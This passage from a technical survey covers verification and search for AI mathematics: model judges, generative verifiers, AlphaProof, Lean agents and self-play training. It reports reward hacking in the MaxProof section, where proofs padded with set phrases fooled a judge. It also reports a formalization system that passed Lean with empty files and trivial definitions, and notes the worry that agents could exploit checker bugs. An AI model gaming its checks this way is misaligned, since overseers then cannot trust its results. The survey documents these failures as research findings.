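Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question and had a model judge each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had no gap with almost every judging method. When the judge wrote out its reasons and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to pre-train the model, though the absolute gap did not. When they paired different models, a larger judge widened the gap and a larger generator narrowed it, because a stronger generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

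They then tried two tasks that should, in theory, be opposite extremes. Checking should be far easier than solving in 4 by 4 Sudoku, but a model that doesn't know the answer to a trivia question has little to check its answer against. The table shows the results for three sizes of the Qwen-2 model, each judging its own answers.

| Parameters | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
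|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points | 13.9% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |

On trivia the gap was close to zero at every size, as expected. On Sudoku the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by filtering its own answers, but the smaller ones gained nothing because they couldn't check the grids, although a very short program could have. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in training and very little Sudoku.

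### Facts and stories

Davidson and colleagues controlled what the models had seen and got a different result for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. In every case the model could tell a true statement of the fact from a false one before it could produce the fact when asked. Further training on unrelated material badly damaged recall but harmed recognition much less.

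In the main experiments of Davidson and colleagues, someone else supplies the false statement, while in those of Song and colleagues, the judge sees the model's own wrong answers, which are the ones the model found most plausible. A search also has to judge the model's own answers. Guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on an open one, so raw accuracies on the two kinds of question aren't comparable. Davidson and colleagues therefore define a corrected score that subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing.

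They found the same order in commercial models from OpenAI and Google, which they asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Where little had been written about an event, the models could neither recall nor recognise the result. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with more still they could do both. The gap between recognising and recalling facts is therefore widest at moderate coverage and closes once a model knows a subject well.

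A model can also be better at producing a correct answer than at judging one. When Davidson and colleagues retrained a model with a new answer to an old question, the model switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the outdated one as correct too.

For creative writing, Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories to the same prompt, compare every pair and keep the overall winner. Even with only two candidates, the winner beat a single generated story more than half the time. Its advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. But the judge was another language model, GPT-5.2, so this result shows only that the small models' preferences agree with a large model's. Better evidence comes from training the 4-billion-parameter model on its own comparisons. Human readers preferred the trained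 model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

### A theorem that does not need checking to be easier

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, defend verification without assuming that it is easier than generation. They compare two ways of training a model to use a budget of H tokens. An imitating method trains the model to copy n correct solutions from an expert. A verifying method uses n of the model's own attempts, right and wrong, each with a score.

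The score rewards speed as well as correctness. It is zero for every token until the solution appears and one for every token after that, so a model that finds the answer 300 tokens into a budget of 1,000 earns about 700. The theorem bounds how far each method falls short of the best expert that stays within a set statistical distance of the original model. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

shortfall with imitation: at least H/√n, in the worst case
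shortfall with verification: at most H/n

If the number of training examples, n, grows in proportion to H, the first grows as √H and the second stays constant. When H and n are both 10,000, they are 100 and 1.

Imitation does badly because the correct solutions differ. Some are direct and others take unnecessary steps, but the examples aren't labeled to show which are better. Many slightly different experts could have produced the same solutions, so copying alone gives no basis for choosing which expert to follow. A score on each attempt provides that basis.

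The result requires that the original model's solutions vary widely in how quickly they succeed (heterogeneity) and that the model have a reasonable chance of producing an attempt clearly better than its own average (anti-concentration). The bound for verification worsens in proportion as this chance shrinks, so the theorem gives no guarantee on problems the model never solves. Setlur and colleagues estimated the chance on MATH at about a quarter of the model's accuracy, or about 1% for a problem it solves 4% of the time.

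The theorem also assumes that the training scores are accurate. It shows how much a test helps someone who already has one, but not how hard the test is to build. It also doesn't guarantee that the gap in accuracy widens as H grows. The largest possible total score grows in proportion to H, so a gap that grows as √H is a shrinking share of it.

In experiments with Llama models on MATH, the accuracy gap between best-of-N with a trained scorer and imitation widened, and best-of-N needed only an eighth of the computation per problem to match imitation. Best-of-N scored 4.7 points higher on the problems where the model's solutions varied most, but 2.1 points lower where they were much alike. Setlur and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the scorer's mistakes.

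### Scorers that write out their reasons

Most of the learned scorers described so far read a solution and return a number. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to write a critique first. The model reads the problem x and the solution y, goes through the steps in a written passage v, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over K separate critiques:

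r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ)

K is 32 by default. Another model wrote the training critiques with a reference solution for comparison, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that reached the right verdict. When the model had no reference, many of the critiques they kept were poor, because guessing gets the verdict right half the time.

One of their examples shows the benefit of a critique. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix and gets Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The solution treats $10 as the price of the pair before the discount, so it puts his savings at $42 instead of $34. An ordinary scorer gave this solution 0.999. The critique took the word "each" into account, and the averaged score was 0.0015.

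On GSM8K, a 9-billion-parameter scorer of this kind raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, choosing among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was less decisive on harder material. After training on school problems only, it gave 0.438 to a competition solution with a plain slip in algebra, so a good many of its critiques must have missed the slip. (The ordinary scorer gave that solution 0.827.)

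These gains require extra computation. If a critique is about as long as the solution it examines, 32 critiques take about 32 times as much computation as writing the solution did. Judging is then worthwhile because it adds accuracy, even though it no longer saves computation.

### Judging proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended written judgments to proofs, with no reference solution for the judge to consult. Mathematicians marked a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the judge learned to predict the marks. But a judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark for an invented reason, so Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the first one reported exist and justify the mark. After the meta-verifier's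 verdict was added to the first judge's reward, the average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the marks became no more accurate.

When the generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed this by basing 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that submits a worthless proof and rates it as worthless can receive a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect receives nothing.

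For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and judged each one 64 times, producing 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

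Requiring a proof to pass 64 critiques helps only if the judge has some chance of detecting a flaw. If each critique has a 5% chance of catching the flaw, and the critiques are independent, a flawed proof passes all 64 about 4% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, the proof passes less than one time in a million.

Later systems have kept the same parts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. In repeated rounds, a generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it and a reviser rewrites it. Aletheia has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

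### MaxProof and the cost of a false pass

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe a search that uses one model, MiniMax-M3, in four roles with different prompts. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes 32 proofs.
2. The judge examines each proof four times, listing its errors, and the proof keeps the lowest of the four scores.
3. The repairer takes up to four of the best imperfect proofs, avoiding near-duplicates. It writes two new versions of each, one that mends the listed errors and one that tries a different route. The judge scores these too.
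4. The third step repeats for up to ten rounds, or until two proofs have full marks.
5. The ranker compares the top four proofs in pairs, with three votes per pair, and the winner is the answer.

Taking the lowest score guards against false passes, in which the judge accepts a flawed proof. If one reading passes 90% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and the readings are independent, four readings will all pass 66% of the sound proofs and 0.16% of the flawed ones. With dozens of candidates, the search can still succeed after losing a third of its sound proofs, but a flawed proof that passes can end up as the answer. The rule about two perfect proofs also guards against false passes.

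MiniMax had learned this from an earlier training run, in which the reward for each proof came from a single judge using a marking scheme. *MaxProof*, the company's own article on the system, reports that the share of proofs that scored high in training but low with an independent judge rose from 2.9% to 8.0% during the run. The proofs nearly tripled in length, most adopted the same headings, and phrases such as "it can be shown" replaced the hard part of the argument. In a sample of 30 proofs from late in the run with perfect training scores, the independent judge found only 17% correct.

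One of those proofs shows how hard judging can be. The problem, from the 2010 IMO, asks whether two kinds of move can shift coins among six boxes until the last box holds a certain enormous number and the rest are empty. The correct answer is yes. The proof gave that answer without showing how to reach the positions it relied on, but the training judge gave it full marks. The independent judge gave it 0.05, partly because of a flawed argument that the target is impossible. That argument gave each coin a weight of 1 in the first box, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on, and claimed that no move changes the remainder when the total weight is divided by 2011. But one of the moves takes a coin from the first box and adds two to the second, which raises the total by 3. The independent judge was right to reject the proof, but Chen and colleagues repeat its false conclusion that the target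 is impossible. A meta-verifier like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

When training M3, MiniMax had three judges score each proof and used the lowest score. One judge had no marking scheme and only looked for errors. Before the judges saw the proofs, a program discarded malformed ones and another model removed set phrases and headings from the rest. M3 then learned to reproduce the resulting verdicts so that it could act as the judge in the search.

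| Contest | M3, one attempt | M3 with the search | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 35 | 42 |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 26 | 36 | 42 |

With the search, both scores are high enough for a human gold medal. Nine of the twelve final proofs received full marks, and an expert review found all nine complete and correct. Repair clearly mattered at the IMO, where four problems had no perfect proof among the first 32 but got one later. At least three of the American problems had a perfect proof from the start, and the search only had to select it. Chen and colleagues report no run that draws 32 proofs and picks one, so the totals don't separate the value of choosing proofs from the value of repairing them. It is also unclear whether the judge had a reference solution, which would make judging much easier. In the description of the search, the judge receives only the problem and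 the proof, but the published prompt template has a place for a reference solution.

The failures had different causes. On the last IMO problem, every proof in every round scored zero, so there was no better proof to select. On one American problem, a repair in the eighth round produced a proof worth 6 points out of 7, but the ranker ranked a 2-point proof higher because of its style.

### When the judge makes the generator's mistakes

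A judge that reasons in words can make any kind of mistake a generator can, such as getting arithmetic wrong, accepting a false lemma or forgetting a condition. If the judge and the generator are the same model, they are also likely to make mistakes in the same places. Song and colleagues found that when models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

Repeated checks remove only the errors that vary from one reading to the next. Suppose that 10% of flawed proofs contain a mistake the judge never sees, and that on each reading it misses 20% of the flaws in the rest. Then 28% of flawed proofs pass one reading, just over 10% pass four, and 10% still pass 64. Combining different methods of judging can help, because their mistakes overlap less. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three methods, the 72-billion-parameter model's gap on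 their test was 3.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 for any single method.

Training the judge doesn't necessarily remove its biases. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that reinforcement learning improved their judges' results on proofs but not their precision on problems with a final answer. They conclude that current models often reward style or correct procedure instead of valid mathematics.

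Skill at mathematics can even make a judge less reliable. A judge that could finish an incomplete proof may fill in the missing step itself and then pass the proof as complete. MiniMax instructed its judge to distinguish what the proof states from what the judge inferred, and counts this among the changes that helped most.

### Whether passing is what was wanted

A test can be easy to run and accurate but still measure the wrong thing. Training models to match reference answers has brought them close to perfect scores on competition problems with numerical answers. But Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach a right answer through faulty logic or lucky errors, and that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and judged invalid proofs to be correct.

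In creative writing, the usual substitute for a test is a rubric, a list of qualities for the judge to look for. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed rubric, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but comparisons with the original model's stories showed no consistent improvement.

A valid proof is enough for a contest, but a mathematician often reads a proof to learn why the result is true. The expert review of M3's work found that its full-mark proofs of three fairly routine IMO problems relied heavily on going through every case and did not reach the idea behind the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict judge, which trained the model to argue in the way that is hardest to fault.

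## Search against an exact proof checker

The language models described so far that judge written proofs sometimes accept flawed ones. A proof checker avoids this by requiring every step to be in a formal language with fixed rules. Proving a theorem is then much like playing a board game, with definite positions, legal moves and an exact result.

### A proof as a path through a tree

Lean is a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A goal is a statement that the proof still has to establish. A tactic is an instruction that either fails with an error message or replaces a goal with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

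The theorem below is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The assumption is called h, and the last three lines are the proof.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

| Open goals | Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| q ∧ p | constructor | Splits "q and p" into its two halves | q, p |
| q, p | exact h.2 | Proves q from the second half of h | p |
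| p | exact h.1 | Proves p from the first half of h | None |

In search terms, the open goals are the position and a tactic is a move. At the start, the tactic "exact h" is illegal because h states the two halves in the other order. The tactic "exfalso" is legal, but it changes the goal to proving a contradiction, which is impossible from these assumptions. Lean therefore rules out false steps, such as turning 8 dozen into 80, but allows useless ones, just as the rules of chess allow blunders.

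Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them to be correct. They produce a fully detailed proof, which a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which closes a goal without proving it. A finished proof may not contain "sorry", but a program can use it to check the outline of an argument before filling in the parts.

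### Why the hardest part sets the value

In ordinary text, a solver needs only one continuation that works. After "constructor", however, both remaining goals have to be proved. A proof search therefore branches over tactics, only one of which has to work, and over the goals that the chosen tactic leaves, all of which have to be proved.

Averaging over those goals would be misleading. Suppose a tactic leaves four goals, and the program has a 99% chance of proving each of three and a 5% chance of proving the last. The average is about 75%, but the chance of proving all four, if they are independent, is just under 5%. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system described below, instead passes back the value of the hardest goal. It counts each tactic as a cost of 1, so with exact values the rule for a goal g is

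V(g) = the largest value, over all tactics a, of −1 + min V(g′)

where the minimum is over the goals g′ that a leaves, and is 0 if there are none. In the example, q and p are worth −1 each and the original goal is worth −2. The proof has three tactics, but the formula counts only the longest branch.

This alternation of largest and smallest values is minimax again, as if an opponent chose which goal the solver had to prove. It also restores a shortcut that single-player search had lost, because one impossible goal is enough to reject a tactic, just as one strong reply refutes a chess move. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that AlphaProof works on the goal with the worst value first because it could otherwise prove three easy goals before discovering that it cannot prove the fourth.

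### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero to Lean. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the open goals, writes candidate tactics and estimates the position's value. The designers first trained the network on 300 billion tokens of text, then on 300,000 pairs of a position and a tactic from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It then learned from its own searches, as AlphaZero does.

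The search uses AlphaZero's selection rule, but a tactic can contain any formula, so the program can't list all the moves. It samples six tactics at a position and draws more if the search keeps returning there, so a useful tactic that the first sample missed can still enter the tree. The priors matter much less than in AlphaZero, so the generator guides the search mainly through which tactics it writes. Hubert and colleagues set the priors' temperature to 200, which by the usual formula gives a tactic with a probability of 50% only about 2% more weight than one with a probability of 1%.

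AlphaZero creates its own training positions by playing against itself, but a prover needs statements to prove. The designers used a language model to translate about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of the same problem. According to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the translator succeeded on the first try about 60% of the time. Wrong translations did little harm in training, because Lean checks proofs exactly whether or not the statement matches the original problem. Many of the statements were false, so AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements. It began with 250 search simulations per statement and increased the number by 17% after each failure, up to 16,000.

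For a hard problem, AlphaProof can also continue training at test time. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and related statements, and AlphaProof learns to prove them while it works on the original. AlphaZero instead uses the same trained network for every position.

The table shows the share of past IMO problems that AlphaProof solved. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.

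| Computation per problem | Trained on variants | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | No | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | No | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Yes | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Yes | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

More search helped in every subject, without the decline that imperfect scorers can cause. Training on variants added as many as 15 points, but it also used 100 times as much computation as the longest plain search in the table, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from training itself. Combinatorics remained hard even with 360,000 times the smallest budget. The checker is equally exact in all three subjects, so the difficulty with combinatorics must come from other parts of the system or from how hard the subject is to express in Lean.

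At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. AlphaGeometry, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth, and the four together were enough for a silver medal. Some of the problems took days of computation.

### Agents that write whole proof files

By 2026, general language models could write long Lean proofs themselves. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and elaborate ways of using them on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

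In the basic agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's error messages and edits again. If the proof is still incomplete at the end of a session, the model adds a note to the file on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. Separate copies of the agent do this without sharing their work.

The full agent adds AlphaProof, which the model can call to prove or disprove individual goals, and a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Lean can check finished proofs exactly and confirm that an outline is sound apart from its gaps, but it can't measure how promising the outline is, so the search also depends on a learned scorer. A cheaper language model compares unfinished proofs, and the agent converts the results into Elo ratings, which it uses in a selection rule similar to AlphaZero's to choose which proofs to develop.

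On problems the agent failed to solve, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the attempts that scorer rated highest often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem. Others relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. These errors wasted effort, but Lean prevented false proofs from being accepted.

The full agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on those nine, and it solved them all. The basic agent cost two to five times as much as the full agent on two of the hardest, numbers 125 and 138, but about half as much on the others. The comparison leaves out the 344 problems that the full agent failed to solve, so it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of them.

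Neither AlphaProof's tree search on its own nor the basic loop with smaller language models solved any of the nine problems. The generator's quality therefore mattered more than the search around it.

### What elaborate search still adds

A more elaborate search can keep a record of what it has already proved. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps its goals in a graph. It first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it writes an outline that proves the goal from several new lemmas, with "sorry" allowed only in the lemmas. If Lean accepts the outline, proving all the lemmas proves the goal. A goal can have several alternative outlines, and two outlines can share a lemma.

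This works like a game program's table of positions. A lemma proved in Lean can be used wherever its assumptions hold, regardless of how the search reached it, whereas merging two similar sentences in ordinary prose is risky. In a test on 60 IMO-style problems, replacing the graph with a tree that couldn't share lemmas lowered the number solved from 25 to 22 in the easier half and from 17 to 12 in the harder half. With so few problems, these differences are uncertain. LEAP also solved the nine Erdős problems from Tsoukalas and colleagues' study.

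LEAP still needs a language model to judge whether an outline is useful. In one case without this judge, the agent unfolded the definitions in a goal and then folded them back, leaving a lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted this because every step was valid. The agent then failed eight times on a competition problem that the full system had solved in two attempts.

Other systems use the same kind of outline. *Turing Agent* (2026) also accepts a split only after Lean confirms that the parts imply the whole. When a lemma fails, *Goedel-Architect* (2026) revises its plan, using any disproof it found, and keeps the lemmas it has already proved.

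In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such planning is worth its cost by giving the same language models a simple loop with good access to Lean. One run of the loop solved 598 of 672 Putnam competition problems, at about $1.08 per problem. The best of four runs of Goedel-Architect with the same model solved 597, at about $1.47 per problem. The loop also did better for its cost than Tsoukalas and colleagues' full agent on five Erdős problems. However, all 16 of the loop's runs failed on problem 125, one of the two problems where the full agent had the clearest advantage.

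A simple loop can involve a lot of search. Some of Moalla and colleagues' successful runs went through more than a thousand rounds of summarising and continuing, and one proof had over 7,000 lines. The language model chose what to try, when to split a goal and when to change approach, instead of following rules set by the designers. Good access to the checker also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier loop, but did better than it in this one on the same budget.

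Structured search is still useful with cheap models. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that each additional proof costs two to three cents, compared with seven to eight cents for methods modelled on two earlier feedback loops. Strong models can solve nearly every problem in some standard tests. *Eureka* (2026) proves 670 of the 672 Putnam problems with an open-weight model in a Lean loop. It spends 86% of its running time writing proofs and 9% checking them.

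On the evidence so far, elaborate search with a strong generator mainly lowers the cost of some hard proofs, and the generator still has to find the right idea. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), models solved only 2 of 68 open problems on a budget of $300 per problem, even though Lean could have verified a correct proof of any of them.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement means the same as the original one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difference with a theorem from calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set (for instance, an interval including its end points) reaches a maximum. It gives three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed statements:

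- The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point and says that some point x has a value at least as high as every other.
- Another omits the requirement that the set contain a point, which makes the statement false, since an empty set has no maximum.
- The last says that for every point y there is a point x with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

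A search can expose the false version by disproving it. The trivial version is more dangerous because the search will quickly find a valid proof, and Lean's output won't show that the theorem is the wrong one.

Search has exposed several mistakes in formal statements. Moalla and colleagues' system disproved a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because the formal statement lacked a hypothesis. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent found proofs of two Erdős problems that relied on an unintended meaning of "density". After people corrected the statements, the agent proved the corrected versions too. But it also solved a problem for real-valued functions when the problem's author had meant complex-valued ones, and the mismatch became clear only when someone asked him.

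Automatic translation needs particular care because a translator that keeps revising until the code compiles can learn to pass the compiler's checks without preserving the meaning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system whose first five translations were all empty files, which Lean accepts without errors. When its developers required at least one definition, the system defined the key concept as "True". After they ruled that out, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.

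*FaithformBench* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of unfaithful translation. Error induction turns a valid step into a false one, silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one, and semantic drift changes the meaning in some other way. Silent correction is especially harmful when Lean is used to check someone's reasoning, because it removes the mistake before Lean can detect it.

*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often this kind of failure happens in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In a common case, a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes did not match. The Lean version couldn't compile with that error, so the system fixed the error while trying to make the code compile.

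To catch translation errors in 492 formalized conjectures about number sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. This catches many wrong definitions, but not a mistranslated claim about a correctly defined sequence. They also reviewed the results by hand, and counted 44 conjectures as correctly translated and newly proved.

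### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and has no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

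The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, sooner than anyone could have read it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiled and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. One checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge had worked with Claude for months to produce the proof.

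The communities used several checkers because a kernel is a program and can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models helped people find several such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had seen no agent try this without being asked to, but he responded to the worry by writing a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

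The formal statement needed a separate check, and people had already done most of that work for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a version of the statement in Mathlib, and experts had examined it. The communities put this version in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Alpöge's release also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, which it formalizes in its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause and shows that replacing a single "less than" sign with "less than or equal to" would make one of them false. A person has to read the roughly twenty lines of this kind, but the checker can handle the rest of the 17 million.

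The episode shows that an exact checker lets people rely on a proof no one has yet understood. It provides little evidence about which search method works best, because an expert guided the model throughout and no one compared the method with another.

### Tests that check only some inputs

Software tests, like proof checkers, report a pass or a failure automatically, but each test covers only a single input or a limited set of them. A function that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year passes tests on 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024. It is wrong about 2100, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The function is wrong in 3 years out of every 400, so tests on 100 randomly chosen years would miss the mistake about 47% of the time.

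Imperfect tests matter more when a search produces many candidate programs. If correct programs are rare, most of the programs that pass can be wrong, even when the tests pass only a small fraction of the wrong ones. The same is true of a learned scorer. A proof checker that never passes a false proof doesn't have this problem, however rarely the model succeeds.

Lean can also check proofs about programs, and these cover every possible input. *Eureka* reports proofs for 850 of 866 such tasks. The difficulty then lies in writing the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, had to revise its specification extensively to match their intent. If the specification defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, a valid proof will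 show that the faulty function meets it.

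## Training the generator on the results of search

A search program usually keeps only the move or answer it selects and discards the rest of its work. AlphaGo Zero also used the results of each search to train the network that had guided it, and the improved network made later searches stronger.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

Silver and colleagues started from a network with random weights, and the program then repeated these steps:

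1. The program plays games against itself. In each position s it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and turns the visit counts N(a) into probabilities π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). A lower temperature τ gives more weight to the most visited moves.
2. It draws its move from π and continues until the game ends. The rules then supply the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
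3. It stores s, π and z for every position in the game.
4. Training on positions from recent games moves the network's move probabilities p towards π and its value estimate v towards z.
5. The updated network guides the next games.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

where the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values the position at 0.2. The search returns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the player to move goes on to win. The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search.

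The value output has much less to learn from than the policy output. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that a game gives a separate policy target for every position but only one independent result, which can slow the training of the value output.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted expert moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Experiments with MuZero in *On the role of planning* suggest that planning helps most during learning, when it is used to compute the training targets and generate the games.

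### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same loop, which they called expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a fast network that learns to imitate it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies the method as approximate policy iteration, the standard method of alternately evaluating and improving a policy, except that the improvement step looks several moves ahead instead of one.

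"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" tested expert iteration on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The apprentice, a neural network, first learned from a plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, it eventually won 87 of 162 games against that MCTS. A new search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the old one. Doubling the old search's simulations would have given a win rate of only 56%.

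The training target also affected playing strength. One network learned to predict the move that the search chose, and another learned the full distribution of the search's visits across moves. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training on visit counts penalises a network less for confusing two moves that are nearly equally good.

Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE when both started from the same network. REINFORCE adjusts the policy using only the results of its own games. Anthony and colleagues explain that the gain in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and on how closely the apprentice can copy it. A language model's training can fail because the expert is not much better than the model or because the model cannot copy it closely enough.

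### When search is sure to improve the policy

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement as a change that makes the policy no worse in any state and better in at least one. AlphaGo Zero's designers described MCTS as a policy improvement operator, but it is one only under certain conditions.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit counts compute. With A legal moves and N simulations, the share of visits that each move receives approximates the policy y that maximises

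Σₐ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(p, y), with λ = c · √N / (A + N)

The first term is the average value of the moves under y. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y has moved from the prior p. The penalty λ shrinks as the search gets longer, so the values gradually outweigh the prior. The table applies this to the three moves from the earlier PUCT example, with c = 1 and the averages held fixed.

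| Move | Prior | Average Q | Policy after 16 simulations | Policy after 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 56.8% | 24.9% |
| B | 30% | 0.55 | 36.6% | 73.6% |
| C | 10% | 0.40 | 6.5% | 1.6% |

The formula shows why search tends to help. The penalty is zero when y equals the prior, so the best y must have at least as high an average value as the prior. If each Q(a) is the exact value of a move under the old policy, then replacing the prior with the best y in every state gives a policy improvement.

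Visit counts only approximate the best y, however, and they do so poorly when there are few simulations. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0, even though it evaluates both moves perfectly.

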